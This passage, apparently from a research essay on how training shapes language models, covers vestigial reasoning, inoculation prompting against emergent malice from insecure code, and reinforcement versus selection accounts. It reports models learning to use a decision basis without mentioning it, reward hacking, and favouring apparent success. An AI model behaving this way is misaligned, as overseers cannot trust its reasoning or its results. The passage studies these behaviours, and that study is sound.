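
Some of the reasoning models write may be left over from training, like the remark in the two-step example. On this view, reasoning becomes more common if it tends to precede rewarded answers, and it can persist after the model no longer needs it. Such text is called *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

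In one test, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian. It still gave mostly the same answers when it had to respond without writing any reasoning first, so it had learned to apply the rule directly.

The theory also explains why training sometimes makes a model mention the real basis for its decisions less often. If the hidden rule is to approve people with a positive income, a model that mentions income will probably decide correctly, so the reward reinforces mentioning it. If the rule is to approve people with a negative income, a model that mentions income will usually decide wrongly, so the reward favours reasoning about something else, even as the model learns to use income without mentioning it.

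A small penalty on length might remove useless reasoning, since training would then favor dropping it. But it could also train the model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it. The loan result is weaker evidence for harder tasks, where a model may be unable to reach the answer without intermediate steps. It does show that a model can write sensible reasoning before a correct answer without using that reasoning to produce the answer.

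### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, trainers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and drop the request once the model is in use. In one experiment from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws. Training on such code can make a model broadly malicious, even in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers told the model in the training prompts that it was a malicious, evil assistant, it very rarely behaved maliciously afterwards without that instruction.

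This resembles blocking, with the instruction as the cue that already predicts the behaviour. In delta-rule terms, let the instruction start with strength $A$ and the default context with strength zero. If both are present throughout training and learn at the same rate, the default context ends with strength

$$\frac{1 - A}{2}$$

Without the instruction, it would end at 1. An instruction that already produces the behaviour at a strength of 0.8 cuts this to 0.1. An instruction that initially has no effect still cuts it to 0.5, because the learning is divided between the two cues. This second reduction would be overshadowing rather than blocking, so a good test is whether inoculation works better when the original model already follows the instruction reliably.

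The perfect-labels experiment fits the same pattern in reverse. The instruction to pass the tests had produced the reasoning, but the researchers removed that instruction from the training prompts, so the model had to learn to produce the reasoning by default. When they kept the instruction, it already accounted for the reasoning, and the model mostly learned to be honest despite the instruction.

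Blocking explains less well how inoculated models behave under other prompts. They readily became malicious when told "You are evil". This is consistent with blocking, since the instruction should hold most of the associative strength, and the original model might have obeyed the same prompt to some degree. But telling them that they write code, whether insecure or secure, also brought out some malicious behaviour. If blocking were complete, a cue like that would have almost no strength, and a model that had learned only the rule "be malicious when told to be" would not behave this way either. The result is easier to explain if the behaviour became partly attached to several cues present in training, including writing code.

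Inoculation can therefore reduce a behaviour in ordinary use without removing it from the model. It also requires the trainer to know which behaviour to ask for. In the earlier experiments with competing text features, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the model rely on it more, so an instruction can steer learning either toward a feature or away from it.

### Strengthened computations or selected motivations

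Alex Turner, who suggested the perfect-labels experiment, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than giving the model a goal. Predicting what a model will learn therefore requires knowing why it took the rewarded actions. Two models could earn identical rewards but generalise differently if one had been thinking about cheating each time it answered honestly. The best argument for this view is that it closely follows how the policy gradient works. Turner says the view led him to expect that training on correct outcomes could still teach the wrong behaviour.

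However, the literal claim is too strong. A reply to the post points out that gradient descent makes whichever change in the weights most easily raises the probability of the same output, and this may involve a different computation from the one that produced it. The perfect-labels experiment supports this objection. The original reasoning came from a model that was following an instruction to pass the tests, but the instruction was absent during fine-tuning, and GPT-4o learned from text that another model had written. The training must therefore have made the written reasoning more likely in some way other than simply strengthening the original computation.

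The alternative is to treat training as selection among motivations, such as wanting to be helpful or wanting to appear successful, that favours those leading to high reward. The best argument for this view is that it can make predictions without a record of every episode. In the mazes, we only need to notice that a desire for the cheese and a desire for the corner would earn the same reward. The view also describes the agent's later behaviour well, because the agent found its way to the corner in a coordinated way, which would be clumsy to describe as a long list of separately strengthened habits.

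The *behavioural selection model* makes this view more precise. It describes a model's choices as the result of votes by patterns of computation inside it. A pattern gains influence when it votes for an action that training rewards, and loses it when it votes for one that training discourages. Thornley and colleagues use this to explain tie training. Suppose two responses are equally good but one looks more successful. The pattern that favours apparent success votes for that response by a margin of 1. Training then pushes the pattern's influence up by 0.27 if the coin flip picks that response, and down by 0.73 if it picks the other. The pattern that favours real quality does not vote, so it is unaffected.

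The difference between these pushes is $\tanh(1/2) \approx 0.46$, the factor in the formula for a tie. Calling the weight on a feature "the influence of a motivation" doesn't change the mathematics. If several motivations influence each choice and each gains or loses influence gradually, selection among them fits the associative account. It fits the hypothesis account only if one motivation controls every choice until a failure removes it.

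The two views differ over patterns that have little effect on reward. Pure selection doesn't explain why useless reasoning would become common, whereas the reinforcement view predicts that it can spread by accompanying success. The loan experiment and the two-step calculation favour the reinforcement view. But selection could matter more in the long run, especially if training also penalises long reasoning or large weights. The drop in hacking in GPT-4.1 suggests that honest outcomes can outweigh suspicious reasoning when a model starts out hacking often.

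A reply to the post proposes a test of whether later incentives or the history of training matters more. After the fine-tuning that increased hacking, researchers would continue with ordinary reinforcement learning and discard every hack. The later incentives would matter more if the extra hacking disappeared, and the history would matter more if it persisted. Researchers would have to count hacks and hack-related reasoning separately, because training that only discards hacks does not discourage a model from considering a hack and then answering honestly.
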